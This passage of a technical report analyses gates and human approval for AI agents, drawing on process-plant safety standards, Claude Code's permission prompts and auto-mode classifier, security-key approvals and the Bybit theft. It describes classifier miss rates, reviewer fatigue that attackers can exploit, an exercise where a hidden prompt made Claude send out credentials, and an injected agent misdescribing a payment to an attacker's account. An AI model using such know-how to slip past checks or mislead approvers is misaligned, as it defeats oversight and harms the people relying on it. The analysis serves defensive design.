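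Signed updates make the signing key a new target. An attacker who has the key can sign a policy with a refund cap of a million dollars, and it will pass every check without the attacker having to break the hardware or trick the agent. One signature could change thousands of gates at once, so an honest mistake in a policy could also stop legitimate work on every machine. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee would not help in either case, because it covers only the enforcement of whatever policy is in place.

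An attacker who cannot forge a policy update might still block one. The gate would then keep enforcing a rule the operator had corrected, or keep granting a permission the operator had withdrawn. Giving each policy an expiry date limits how long this can last, but a gate that fails closed would refuse everything if the next update arrived after the old policy expired.

The operator can keep the signing key in an HSM, try each policy on a few machines first and require several people to sign, as Das proposes. These precautions slow urgent corrections. If three people have to sign and one is unavailable, the gate will keep refusing legitimate refunds until that person can sign. An operator could let one person tighten the rules and require three to loosen them. That would allow a quick response to an attack, but correcting a false denial usually means loosening a rule, so it would still need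 all three signatures.

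## Cost and needless stops in the safety systems of process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have long used separate hardware that can shut a process down regardless of what the main controller does. Defenders of hardware gates often cite this practice, and Reichwein calls the similarity "a direct engineering homology". The plants' experience concerns physical devices, unlike the tests of CaMeL and PCAS.

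### Control and shutdown as separate systems

A plant normally has two control systems. The basic process control system runs the plant, for instance by adjusting a valve to hold pressure steady. The safety instrumented system monitors for a few dangerous conditions and acts only when one occurs. It consists of sensors, a controller called the logic solver, and final elements such as shutdown valves.

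*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a pipe built for 139 bar that feeds equipment built for 48 bar. Three sensors measure the pressure. If at least two read 48 bar, the logic solver closes two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow alone.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009) reproduces the 2003 text of IEC 61511. IEC (2026) dates the current edition to 2016, with an amendment from 2017. That edition keeps the same fundamental principles, according to the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur.

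Under IEC 61511, the main controller must be independent enough that its faults can't disable the safety system, unless the controller itself meets the safety standard. The two systems may share a device only after the risk has been analyzed. If they shared one pressure sensor and it stuck at 40 bar, the main controller could let the pressure rise and the safety system would not react. A refund gate has the same weakness if it checks purchases in a database that the agent can edit.

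After a shutdown, the plant stays in its safe state until somebody resets the system. Staff normally also have an emergency stop button that works without the logic solver.

### Safety integrity levels

The standards grade each safety function by how likely it is to fail when the plant needs it. The grade covers the whole chain from sensor to valve, so a very reliable logic solver cannot make up for a valve that sticks.

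| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Suppose the pressure would pass its limit once in ten years, and the company will accept a burst pipe once in 50,000 years. The shutdown may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands, or 0.02%, which is SIL 3. The company could also combine a SIL 1 and a SIL 2 system. SIL 4 is rare in process plants. Under the standard, designers who seem to need it are to consider a safer process or more layers of protection.

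The percentages mainly describe random equipment failures. According to the standard, engineers can judge many design mistakes only qualitatively. Deliberate attacks are largely outside its scope. IEC (2026) describes a third edition of IEC 61508, on which voting is due to close in November 2026. That edition sets no requirements for malicious action beyond those on hazard analysis, and it refers readers to separate security standards. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

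A SIL 3 rating would therefore be weak evidence that a gate can withstand a hostile agent. If a gate missed a random 0.05% of harmful actions, an agent that made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that used a gap in the rules, rather than relying on random misses, would get through every time.

The standards also restrict AI inside the safety system. The 2003 text excludes it from general-purpose controllers that a plant adopts for SIL 2 based on their past use. The draft third edition, as published by BSI, the British standards body, allows some AI software, with additional requirements for one class.

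### Voting between channels

A channel is a sensor, or a chain of devices, that can signal for a stop. Let *q* be the probability that a channel fails to signal when a stop is needed, and let *s* be the average number of times a year that it signals needlessly. Suppose *q* is 1% and *s* is 0.1.

If either of two independent channels can stop the plant, a stop is missed only when both fail, which has probability *q*², or 0.01%. But a false alarm from either channel also stops the plant, so needless stops double to 0.2 a year.

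If both channels must agree, one false alarm does nothing unless the other channel also gives one before staff repair the first. Write *m* for the repair time in years. Ye's formulas for needless stops, without shared causes of failure, are then:

`both must agree: needless stops a year ≈ 2 × s² × m`

`two of three must agree: needless stops a year ≈ 6 × s² × m`

Ye expects repairs to take less than 100 hours, so *m* can be 0.01 years, or about 88 hours. Requiring both channels to agree makes needless stops very rare, but either channel can then block a necessary stop by failing, which raises the probability of a missed stop to about 2%. If two of three channels must vote to stop, the plant misses a stop only when at least two channels fail, which has a probability of 3*q*² − 2*q*³, or about 0.03%.

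| Arrangement | Missed stops | Needless stops a year | Missed stops, 5% shared causes | Needless stops a year, 5% shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Either of two can stop | 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.2 |
| Both of two must agree | 2% | 0.0002 | 2% | 0.005 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.0006 | 0.08% | 0.006 |

Two-out-of-three voting prevents most failures of both kinds, but it needs a third channel. The figures for missed stops are slightly too low because hidden faults accumulate between tests, so both channels are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Ye's formulas account for this and give 0.013% instead of 0.01% when either of two channels can trigger a stop, and 0.04% instead of 0.03% for two-out-of-three voting.

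Shared causes of failure matter more than independent failures. Two sensors may fail together if they come from the same faulty batch or depend on the same power supply. According to Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, many plants assume that 1% to 5% of failures have a shared cause, although poor engineering can make the share much higher. At 5%, shared causes add 0.05 percentage points to the probability of a missed stop, which is five times the probability that two independent channels both fail.

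For agents, "either can stop" means that both gates must approve an action. If each gate wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate actions, two independent gates refuse almost 2%. Two HSMs that apply the same policy are not independent, because both will enforce any mistake in it. A second device protects against a breakdown, but protecting against a bad rule requires a second policy written by other people, preferably using other data.

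### The harm from needless stops

IEC 61508 classes a needless stop as a safe failure because it normally leaves the plant in a safe state. It can still cause lost production, stress on equipment, and hazards while staff restore the process, according to *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008).

Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, include examples in which needless activation is itself dangerous, such as an airbag that inflates while somebody is driving and a valve that closes at the outlet of an oil and gas separator. The safety system can also respond correctly to a misleading signal, as when reflected sunlight sets off a flame detector.

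Ye warns that frequent needless stops undermine operators' trust, and that staff may then bypass the safety system temporarily or permanently. A false denial can therefore lead to a missed denial later. If a gate blocks several urgent supplier payments, for example, a manager may tell the IT department to give the agent the payment key directly. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of needless stops before they build the system. A company could set a similar limit on its gate's false denials and revise the rules when denials exceed it, before staff look for ways around the gate.

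### The Triton attack of 2017

In 2017, human attackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. They used Triton, malware written for Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) dates the attacks to June and August of that year and attributes them to a Russian government research institute.

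The safety controllers were separate devices, but the networks around them were not separate enough to stop the attackers from moving through the office and plant networks to the safety system. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes the security firm FireEye, which reported that the attackers gained remote access to an engineering workstation and used it to reprogram the controllers. Staff used that workstation to maintain the safety system.

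Bugs in the malware then caused an anomaly. Several controllers detected it and put the plant into its safe state, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. The fail-safe design worked, but the attackers' own mistake triggered it. According to the FBI, the malware was designed to give the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, so a version without those bugs might have stayed hidden until an emergency.

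ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government report on the Triton malware, which it calls HatMan, explains that disabling a safety system does not disrupt a process that is running normally, but is dangerous because attackers could disrupt the process at the same time. Similarly, disabling a gate does no damage until the agent attempts something harmful, so people may not notice that the gate has stopped working.

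Each controller had a physical key that could have blocked the reprogramming. Staff can change a controller's program only when its key is in the "program" position, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, states that the malware needed the key in that position. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) found that the malware exploited no inherent flaw in Schneider's products, but the FBI refers to a vulnerability that the company fixed in 2018. On either account, the attackers needed access to the safety network and a key in the "program" position.

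ICS-CERT advises turning the key only when necessary. It concedes that staff can rarely leave the key in the "run" position permanently, because safety systems need reprogramming when plants change. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends an alarm at the operators' stations whenever the key is in the "program" position.

An agent gate that accepts signed policy updates has a similar weakness, because someone who controls the computer where staff sign the updates may be able to get a harmful one signed. A physical switch on the gate would stop such an update from taking effect remotely, but a company with 1,000 gates would then have to send somebody to every gate to correct one bad rule.

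### Limits and safe states for agents

The comparison with process plants works best where an agent controls a machine. IEC 61511 requires designers to state what each safety function measures, the value at which it acts, the safe state it must reach, and how quickly. A limit on a motor's speed fits this description, and a cap on refunds comes close.

No sensor can measure whether a customer deserves a refund. An agent with shell access can also act in far more ways than a pipe can, so its operator cannot list all the dangerous actions. A gate like those in process plants can enforce a few hard limits on such an agent, but it cannot provide the broad protection that the comparison suggests.

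Safe states are an even bigger problem, because stopping an agent partway through a job can be worse than letting it finish or never letting it start. Suppose an agent has to replace a database password. It changes the password in the database, but the gate blocks the second step, updating the password in the website's settings. The website can no longer reach the database, so customers cannot place orders.

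An operator can reduce this harm by having the gate check both steps before the first one begins, as Weng and colleagues do for whole jobs. The gate could also approve in advance a way to undo the first step, in this case by restoring the old password. But an attacker who had already stolen the old password could benefit from that permission, so it should expire as soon as the job is finished.

Plant engineers also plan for stops that are safe on their own but dangerous when they happen at the same time. If several units release gas at once, they can overload the flare that burns it off. A company whose gate fails closed could have a similar problem if 1,000 agents halted together and staff had to sort out the half-finished work by hand.

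Under IEC 61511, a plant may keep running while staff repair a broken part of its safety system, provided the design can tolerate one fault and the repair is done within a set time. If there is no backup, the plant may run during the repair only with other protection that is at least as strong. A company whose HSM breaks could likewise keep some work going without giving the agent unchecked access, for instance by having two employees check each urgent payment by hand while other payments wait.

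### What a gate costs

IEC sells the complete IEC 61511 series, the standards for safety systems in process plants, for 2,088 Swiss francs. Following the standards costs a plant much more, because it has to analyze its hazards, test the equipment regularly, assess each change and keep records of this work. A hardware gate for agents would need similar upkeep, though nobody appears to have published a full account of what one costs.

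The most detailed account of an agent gate's costs and benefits concerns software. In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, Meiklejohn (2026) built an application with AI coding agents. The agents read the rules, acknowledged them and then broke them, so Meiklejohn added a gate that checked every proposed code change. Each change needed a permit listing the files it could touch, its risk level and the tests offered as evidence. Riskier changes also needed a fresh record showing that the tests had passed.

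In about 100 runs over roughly a week, the gate rejected four changes. All four had failed tests, and other automatic checks that ran the same tests also caught them. The gate found no change that went outside its permitted files and no violation of the risk levels.

The gate also caused more delay as the pace of work rose, and Meiklejohn removed it. Whenever somebody merged another change into the main version of the code, the test record for each unfinished change became invalid and the agent had to run the tests again. This could happen five or six times to one change in a busy week, and the browser tests alone took several minutes each time.

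The sample was small and came from one developer's project. By the same calculation as for Uchibeke's contest, zero unique catches in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The gate may also have changed the agents' behavior by making them declare which files they would touch, so the absence of violations does not show what they would have done without it. Still, the account gives good reason to count only the harm that no other check would have stopped.

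### A break-even calculation

Let *A* be the number of harmful actions a year that would take effect without the gate, *d* the share of them that the gate stops, and *L* the loss from each. On the cost side, *F* is the yearly cost of devices, integration, policy upkeep and audits. *N* is the number of legitimate actions a year, *f* the share that the gate wrongly refuses, and *c* the cost of each false denial. The gate pays for itself if:

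`A × d × L > F + N × f × c`

The following numbers are invented. One agent makes 50,000 supplier payments a year, and a fraudulent payment costs 200,000 dollars. Another sorts 500,000 support messages, and a harmful mistake costs 20 dollars to fix. In both cases, the gate stops 90% of harmful actions and falsely denies 0.5% of legitimate ones. A false denial costs 40 dollars for a payment and 5 dollars for a message. Each gate uses two HSMs that cost 30,000 dollars apiece and last five years.

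| Yearly cost in dollars | Supplier payments | Support messages |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Integration, spread over five years | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Policy upkeep | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Audits | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused work | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| **Total** | **172,000** | **94,500** |
| Harmful actions a year needed to break even | about 1 | 5,250 |

The payment gate covers its cost if the agent attempts about one fraudulent payment a year among 50,000 legitimate ones. If the bank's own checks would have caught half of the fraud, that number rises to about two a year. The message gate covers its cost only if the agent makes a harmful mistake in about one of every 95 messages. A company with such an unreliable agent should improve or replace it instead of buying a gate.

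The cost of wrongly refused payments is easy to underestimate. The payment gate wrongly refuses 250 payments a year. If five of those refusals each leave a job half finished, and each job costs 2,000 dollars to repair, the cost of refused work doubles. If the false denial rate were 5% instead of 0.5%, the total cost for payments would rise from 172,000 to 262,000 dollars.

Sharing a gate makes low-stakes uses cheaper. If the company already runs the payment gate, and adding the support agent costs only 10,000 dollars a year in policy upkeep and 12,500 dollars in refused work, the gate breaks even at 1,250 harmful mistakes a year. That is one in 400 messages, still a high rate for an agent whose mistakes cost 20 dollars each.

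For rare disasters, the result depends almost entirely on a guess about how often they happen. If one fraudulent series of payments could cost 50 million dollars, the payment gate would break even if such an attack came about once in 260 years. No company has enough experience to know whether its risk is higher or lower than that. IEC 61511 notes a principle, accepted in many countries, that plants should keep adding protection until the cost becomes disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Where an agent could injure people, this principle is a better guide than the break-even point because it justifies spending somewhat more than the expected loss.

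In this example, devices account for 7% of the payment gate's yearly cost and 13% of the message gate's. Most of the cost objection therefore applies to software gates too. The company can decide whether hardware is worth buying by comparing the extra cost with the losses from attacks that would defeat a software gate but not a hardware one.

If the hardware accounts for the cost of the devices and half the cost of integration, it adds 32,000 dollars a year to the payment gate. It pays for itself if it prevents one 200,000-dollar loss from tampering about every six years. An attacker who controlled a software gate could probably approve many payments, and if the loss were 2 million dollars, preventing one such attack in about 60 years would be enough. For the support agent, the hardware adds 22,000 dollars a year on the same assumption. Even if tampering caused 1,000 harmful mistakes at once,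 the loss would be 20,000 dollars, so the hardware would have to prevent more than one such attack every year to pay for itself.

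## Human approval in Claude Code and on security keys

A gate can refer a doubtful action to a person, but people answer slowly, and a person who gets too many requests stops reading them. In the earlier example, four one-minute approvals took longer than 200 automatic checks. Approval fatigue is harder to notice than this delay because the person keeps answering the requests. The best measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which checks permissions in software.

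### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

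If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on code in a test environment, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

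The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic alternative was better. But even if real users were three times as attentive, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The command `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains, which even a careful user couldn't learn from the prompt.

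### Fewer prompts through sandboxing

Anthropic first used a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around a program, to reduce the number of permission prompts. The agent can change files in the project folder and connect to approved sites without asking, and needs permission only to go outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut prompts by 84% in internal use.

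A sandbox also works when the user makes the mistake. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that hid an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would reliably have prevented this, because the instruction came from the user.

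The boundary does not protect the data and code inside it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and one with write access to a project can still damage the code.

### Automatic approval and its errors

Anthropic's second change, auto mode, replaces most prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules let through actions that only read data, and edits to files in the project also go ahead unchecked. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a fast filter. If the filter flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about it before deciding.

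The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for its own actions. When the classifier refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in.

| Error | Sample | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
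| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 real actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false denials but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier may treat that as permission to overwrite the change's history.

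*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that left the permitted scope deliberately vague. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing project files. Of the 160 that the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The paper attributes the difference from Anthropic's results to the type of task. Anthropic's figures are a better guide to ordinary use, but a user who gives vague instructions can expect auto mode to miss more dangerous actions and block more safe ones.

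In Anthropic's later experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers refused 143. Auto mode would have allowed only six of those 143, so putting the testers behind the classifier would have raised the total to 943. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic did not publish a new false denial rate with these results, so it is unclear whether the stronger classifier also blocks more legitimate work.

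Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A 500,000-dollar transfer and a YubiKey

IBM, the identity service Auth0 and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey security key, announced an approval system for such high-stakes actions in March 2026. IT Brief New Zealand describes its aim as proving which person authorized an agent's action. IBM gives the example of a 500,000-dollar transfer, which would proceed as follows:

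1. An agent running on IBM's watsonx.ai platform proposes the transfer.
2. A "consent engine" applies the company's policy. It lets routine actions proceed but flags this one.
3. Auth0 contacts the approver on a separate channel, using a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The request reads "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X".
4. The approver accepts or rejects it. For the riskiest actions, acceptance requires a touch on a YubiKey, which produces a signature.

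As in Das's design, the payment system must also refuse any transfer that arrives without this approval.

Yubico claims that the approver is physically present, that the approval belongs to a specific verified identity, and that nobody can replay or remotely manipulate it. The signature itself shows that somebody touched a registered key. To connect the key to a named employee, the employer also has to know that it gave the key to the right person and that nobody else is using it. A PIN helps if someone borrows or steals the key. A fresh challenge for each approval prevents replay.

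None of this shows that the employee read the request, understood it or checked whether Vendor X was owed money. An approver who touches the key out of habit produces the same signature as one who spent ten minutes checking the invoice. IBM says the system provides clear proof that a specific person authorized the action. That proof would help an investigator after a fraudulent transfer, but it wouldn't reverse the transfer.

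The signature must also cover the transfer. In ordinary sign-in, a security key signs a challenge unrelated to any particular payment. Ledger's *Security Key*, documentation for a competing device, explains that an agent can use a session that a person has already opened with a key. If the payment site requires the key only at sign-in, one touch could let the agent make 200 transfers.

To bind an approval to a specific act, the service has to include the exact request in the data the key signs. Yubico says its YubiKey 5.8 has preview support for an extension to the web's sign-in standard that lets a key sign such data. An article republished by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, describes this as a move from guarding the start of a session to authorizing each action. These are vendors' descriptions of what the key can do, and they don't measure how often approvers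 catch a bad request.

### 1,200 requests in eight hours

Okta, which sells Auth0's products, argues that agents work too fast for human approval. In its illustration, agents perform 5,000 operations a minute, and 5 in 10,000 need review. If they all go to one person, the load is:

`5,000 × 5 / 10,000 = 2.5 requests a minute, or 1,200 in eight hours`

Okta derived the first rate from model providers' limits on customer requests and assumed the second, so neither was measured on real agents. Okta also sells automated authorization, which gives it a reason to make human approval look impractical. At 50 operations a minute, Okta's figure for a typical application, the same share would produce only 12 approval requests in eight hours.

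At the higher rate, the approver has 24 seconds for each request, without breaks. If each one takes 20 seconds on average, the approver can handle three a minute, and the earlier queueing formula gives an average of two minutes from request to answer. If each takes 30 seconds, the approver falls behind by one request every two minutes and has 240 waiting at the end of the day. Checking an invoice could easily take a minute. At that pace, 1,200 requests would take 20 hours, so the company would need at least three people reading requests all day.

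The approver could keep up by reading less. In Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who approved every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. At that speed, one person could make all 1,200 decisions in under three hours, but the speed would not help if the decisions were wrong.

### Asking only about high-stakes actions

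The usual reply is to require approval for fewer actions. If the policy flagged 5 operations in 100,000 instead of 5 in 10,000, the approver would get 120 requests in eight hours, or one every four minutes.

Asking for approval less often can even stop more harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this from a model of reviewer fatigue, not an experiment on people. Anthropic's test results can illustrate the argument. A gate that refers every harmful action to a person who has already seen more than 50 prompts would stop about 5% of those actions. A narrower gate that refers only half of the harmful actions, but to a fresh reviewer who refuses 17% of the ones referred, would stop 8.5% of the total.

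Both results are poor, and the narrower gate lets the other half through without review. As with the list of irreversible actions, the result depends on choosing the right half to review.

Yan's study suggests that fewer prompts are not enough by themselves. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who decided on all 18 actions approved 40.3% of these seven. In a second group, a language model handled eight routine actions and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. This group approved 46.1% of the excessive actions. The session was probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the study doesn't show how the two designs would compare over a full working day.

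An automatic check can also introduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgment without enough scrutiny. An approver may assume that the software has already looked for fraud and that their own approval is a formality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind researchers, who expect attackers to exploit this bias by showing reviewers a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. They also expect attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down with requests.

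Yan cites older studies in which people overlooked or misunderstood the permissions that phone apps requested, and older work on reliance on AI that favours interfaces that make people think before they accept. In the experiments on agents, Yan's prompts made no recommendation, so they could not measure automation bias. Neither Yan nor Anthropic followed approvers for months in their own jobs, with their employer's money at risk. Neither used a security key, so their results cannot show whether having to touch one makes people read more carefully or soon becomes another habit.

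### Approving a budget in advance

A person can also approve a limited set of actions at once. A manager might allow up to 40 refunds of at most 50 dollars each to existing customers before six o'clock. One approval replaces up to 40, and the company can lose at most 2,000 dollars. The gate needs a reliable running total, like the one Das proposes, and must require a new approval when the budget is used up. Within the budget, it will allow fraudulent refunds as well as genuine ones.

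People seem to give more thought to larger decisions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, users may reject a plan because they dislike its approach rather than because they see a danger in it.

People may also be unwilling to decide in advance. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as their rule for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions. When the assistant then asked about an excessive action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. This group stopped fewer excessive actions than the people who decided everything case by case, but felt no less in control.

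Yan suggests that the system could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule. After the user approves several messages to the same colleague, for instance, it might offer to allow all messages to that colleague. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people click through familiar prompts and sometimes skip the review when short of time. It suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. A system that learned from those clicks could turn approvals given out of habit or fatigue into permanent permission. The user should at least have to confirm the new rule separately, with its limits clearly shown.

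### Two approvers and a queue

For a large transfer, a company can require approval from two people. If each would refuse 17% of harmful requests and they decide independently, at least one refuses in about 31% of cases:

`1 − (1 − 0.17)² ≈ 0.31`

But requiring two approvals for each request also doubles the number of reviews, from 1,200 to 2,400. If the extra work tires both reviewers so much that each refuses only 5%, together they stop about 10%, less than one fresh reviewer would. They may also not decide independently, because each may rely on the other to check the request.

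Even if approvers don't read requests carefully, requiring two keys also prevents a thief with one stolen key, or one dishonest employee, from approving a transfer alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers who have the expertise to judge the output and do not benefit from its approval. It also recommends moving people between tasks to limit fatigue. For transfers, the second approver could be an accountant who has no connection with the supplier and reviews requests for only part of the day.

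Actions that aren't urgent can wait in a queue. A supplier payment that an agent prepares on Tuesday night can wait until Wednesday morning, when the approver can review it with other invoices from the same supplier. The payment isn't made unless someone approves it. The queue spreads the work more evenly but does not reduce it. At one minute per request, one person can review 480 requests in eight hours, so if 1,200 arrive every day, the backlog grows by 720 a day.

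For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This needs much less attention than a queue, but it reverses the default, so the action goes ahead if the user is in a meeting. That is reasonable for moving a calendar appointment but bad for a 500,000-dollar transfer.

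## What the signers saw in the Bybit theft

A second approver with a second key gives no protection if both approvers rely on the same false display. Thieves exploited this weakness in February 2025 at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Bybit's signers used hardware wallets, so the theft is evidence about real devices, whereas the tests of the replies all ran in software.

### A routine transfer

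A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the signing key for a cryptocurrency account. The owner's computer prepares a transaction and sends it to the device, which shows it on its own screen and signs it after the owner presses a button to confirm. Malware on the computer cannot copy the key or press the button. The owner can also compare the device's screen with the computer's display.

Bybit kept some of its customers' ether, a cryptocurrency, in a cold (offline) wallet. On 21 February 2025, it began a scheduled transfer from there to an online wallet. Bybit's first incident update (2025) reported that more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion, had gone to an unknown address instead. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea and gives about the same sum. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the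 Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion and calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded.

According to Rivas and colleagues, each transaction from the cold wallet needed at least three signers. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. Two hours after the theft, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that all the signers had seen the correct address and transaction data on the website of Safe{Wallet}, the service that collected their signatures, and that the site's URL was genuine. The attackers had tampered with the service so that it displayed one transaction and submitted another for signing.

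The signers believed they were moving ether between two of Bybit's own wallets. But the transaction they signed changed the program that controlled the cold wallet, which let the attackers empty it.

### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

The attackers did not have to steal a signing key, because the people who held the keys signed for them. A week later, Bybit announced that the forensic review had found its own infrastructure intact. Write *r* for the transaction on the website and *r′* for the one that reached the signers' devices:

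`displayed: r`

`signed: Sign_k( H(r′) )`

The signatures were valid and bound to the exact act that took effect, *r′*, but the signers had seen a different act. Requiring three signers did not help much either, because they all relied on one website, and a failure there could mislead all three.

The devices' own screens were the signers' remaining chance to notice the difference. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an expert who said the signers approved without verifying the full details there. A plain payment is easy to check because it has only a recipient and an amount, but an instruction to a smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain) reaches the device as encoded data. A device that cannot decode the instruction can show only the raw data or its hash. A careful signer could compare the hash with one calculated on an independent computer, but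 could not tell from the hash what the transaction would do.

A hardware gate can protect a key perfectly while the key's owner signs something that no person could interpret. To address this, designers have proposed putting readable displays on the device, tying each authorization to a specific action, and generating the displayed text from the action itself instead of the agent's description of it.

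### Readable signing

With readable signing, the device decodes the transaction and shows its effect in ordinary words. In the Bybit theft, the screen might have read "replace the program that controls this wallet". Any signer could then have seen that this was not a transfer and refused to sign it.

The device needs a decoder for each kind of transaction to identify the requested function and what its arguments mean. If the decoder comes from the website that prepared the transaction, an attacker who controls the website can supply a false one. So someone the owner trusts has to sign the decoders, and the device has to check the signatures. If no decoder exists, the owner must either abandon the transaction or sign it without understanding it.

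Xiaoqi Weng (2026), who was not involved in the design for signing whole jobs in advance, argues in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that decoding is harder for agents than for wallets. In Weng's account, a wallet's transaction needs only light decoding to be understood, but an agent's action may reach the gate as a low-level request to the operating system, and the agent may have disguised it. The Bybit theft suggests that wallet transactions can be just as hard to read.

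### An invoice and a different recipient

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay invoice 2203, for 1,840 dollars, to a paper supplier whose bank account ends in 2207. A prompt injection in another document has taken over the agent, and it writes this tool call:

`pay(account = "...9031", amount = 1840, memo = "Invoice 2203")`

It describes the call to the approver as "Pay invoice 2203 to the paper supplier, 1,840 dollars". The amount and the invoice number are right, but the account belongs to the attacker.

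If the approver sees only this description and touches a security key, the attacker gets the money. Act-bound authorization does not prevent this, because the signature matches a request that was wrong from the start.

A trusted display shows the account ending in 9031 because ordinary code outside the agent reads it from the tool call. The approver still has to notice that the number is wrong, and few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. The gate can help by looking up the account in the company's supplier register or warning that the company has never paid it before.

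Each column in the table adds a protection to those on its left. The last column adds a second check of the supplier's record immediately before payment.

| What goes wrong | Act-bound authorization | Trusted display added | Record check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call names the attacker's account from the start | Missed | Caught if the approver notices | Caught if the approver notices |
| The agent changes the account after approval | Caught | Caught | Caught |
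| The agent submits one approval twice | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The company blocks the supplier after approval | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The invoice is a forgery with the attacker's account on it | Missed | Missed unless the approver knows the real account | Missed unless the register holds the real account |

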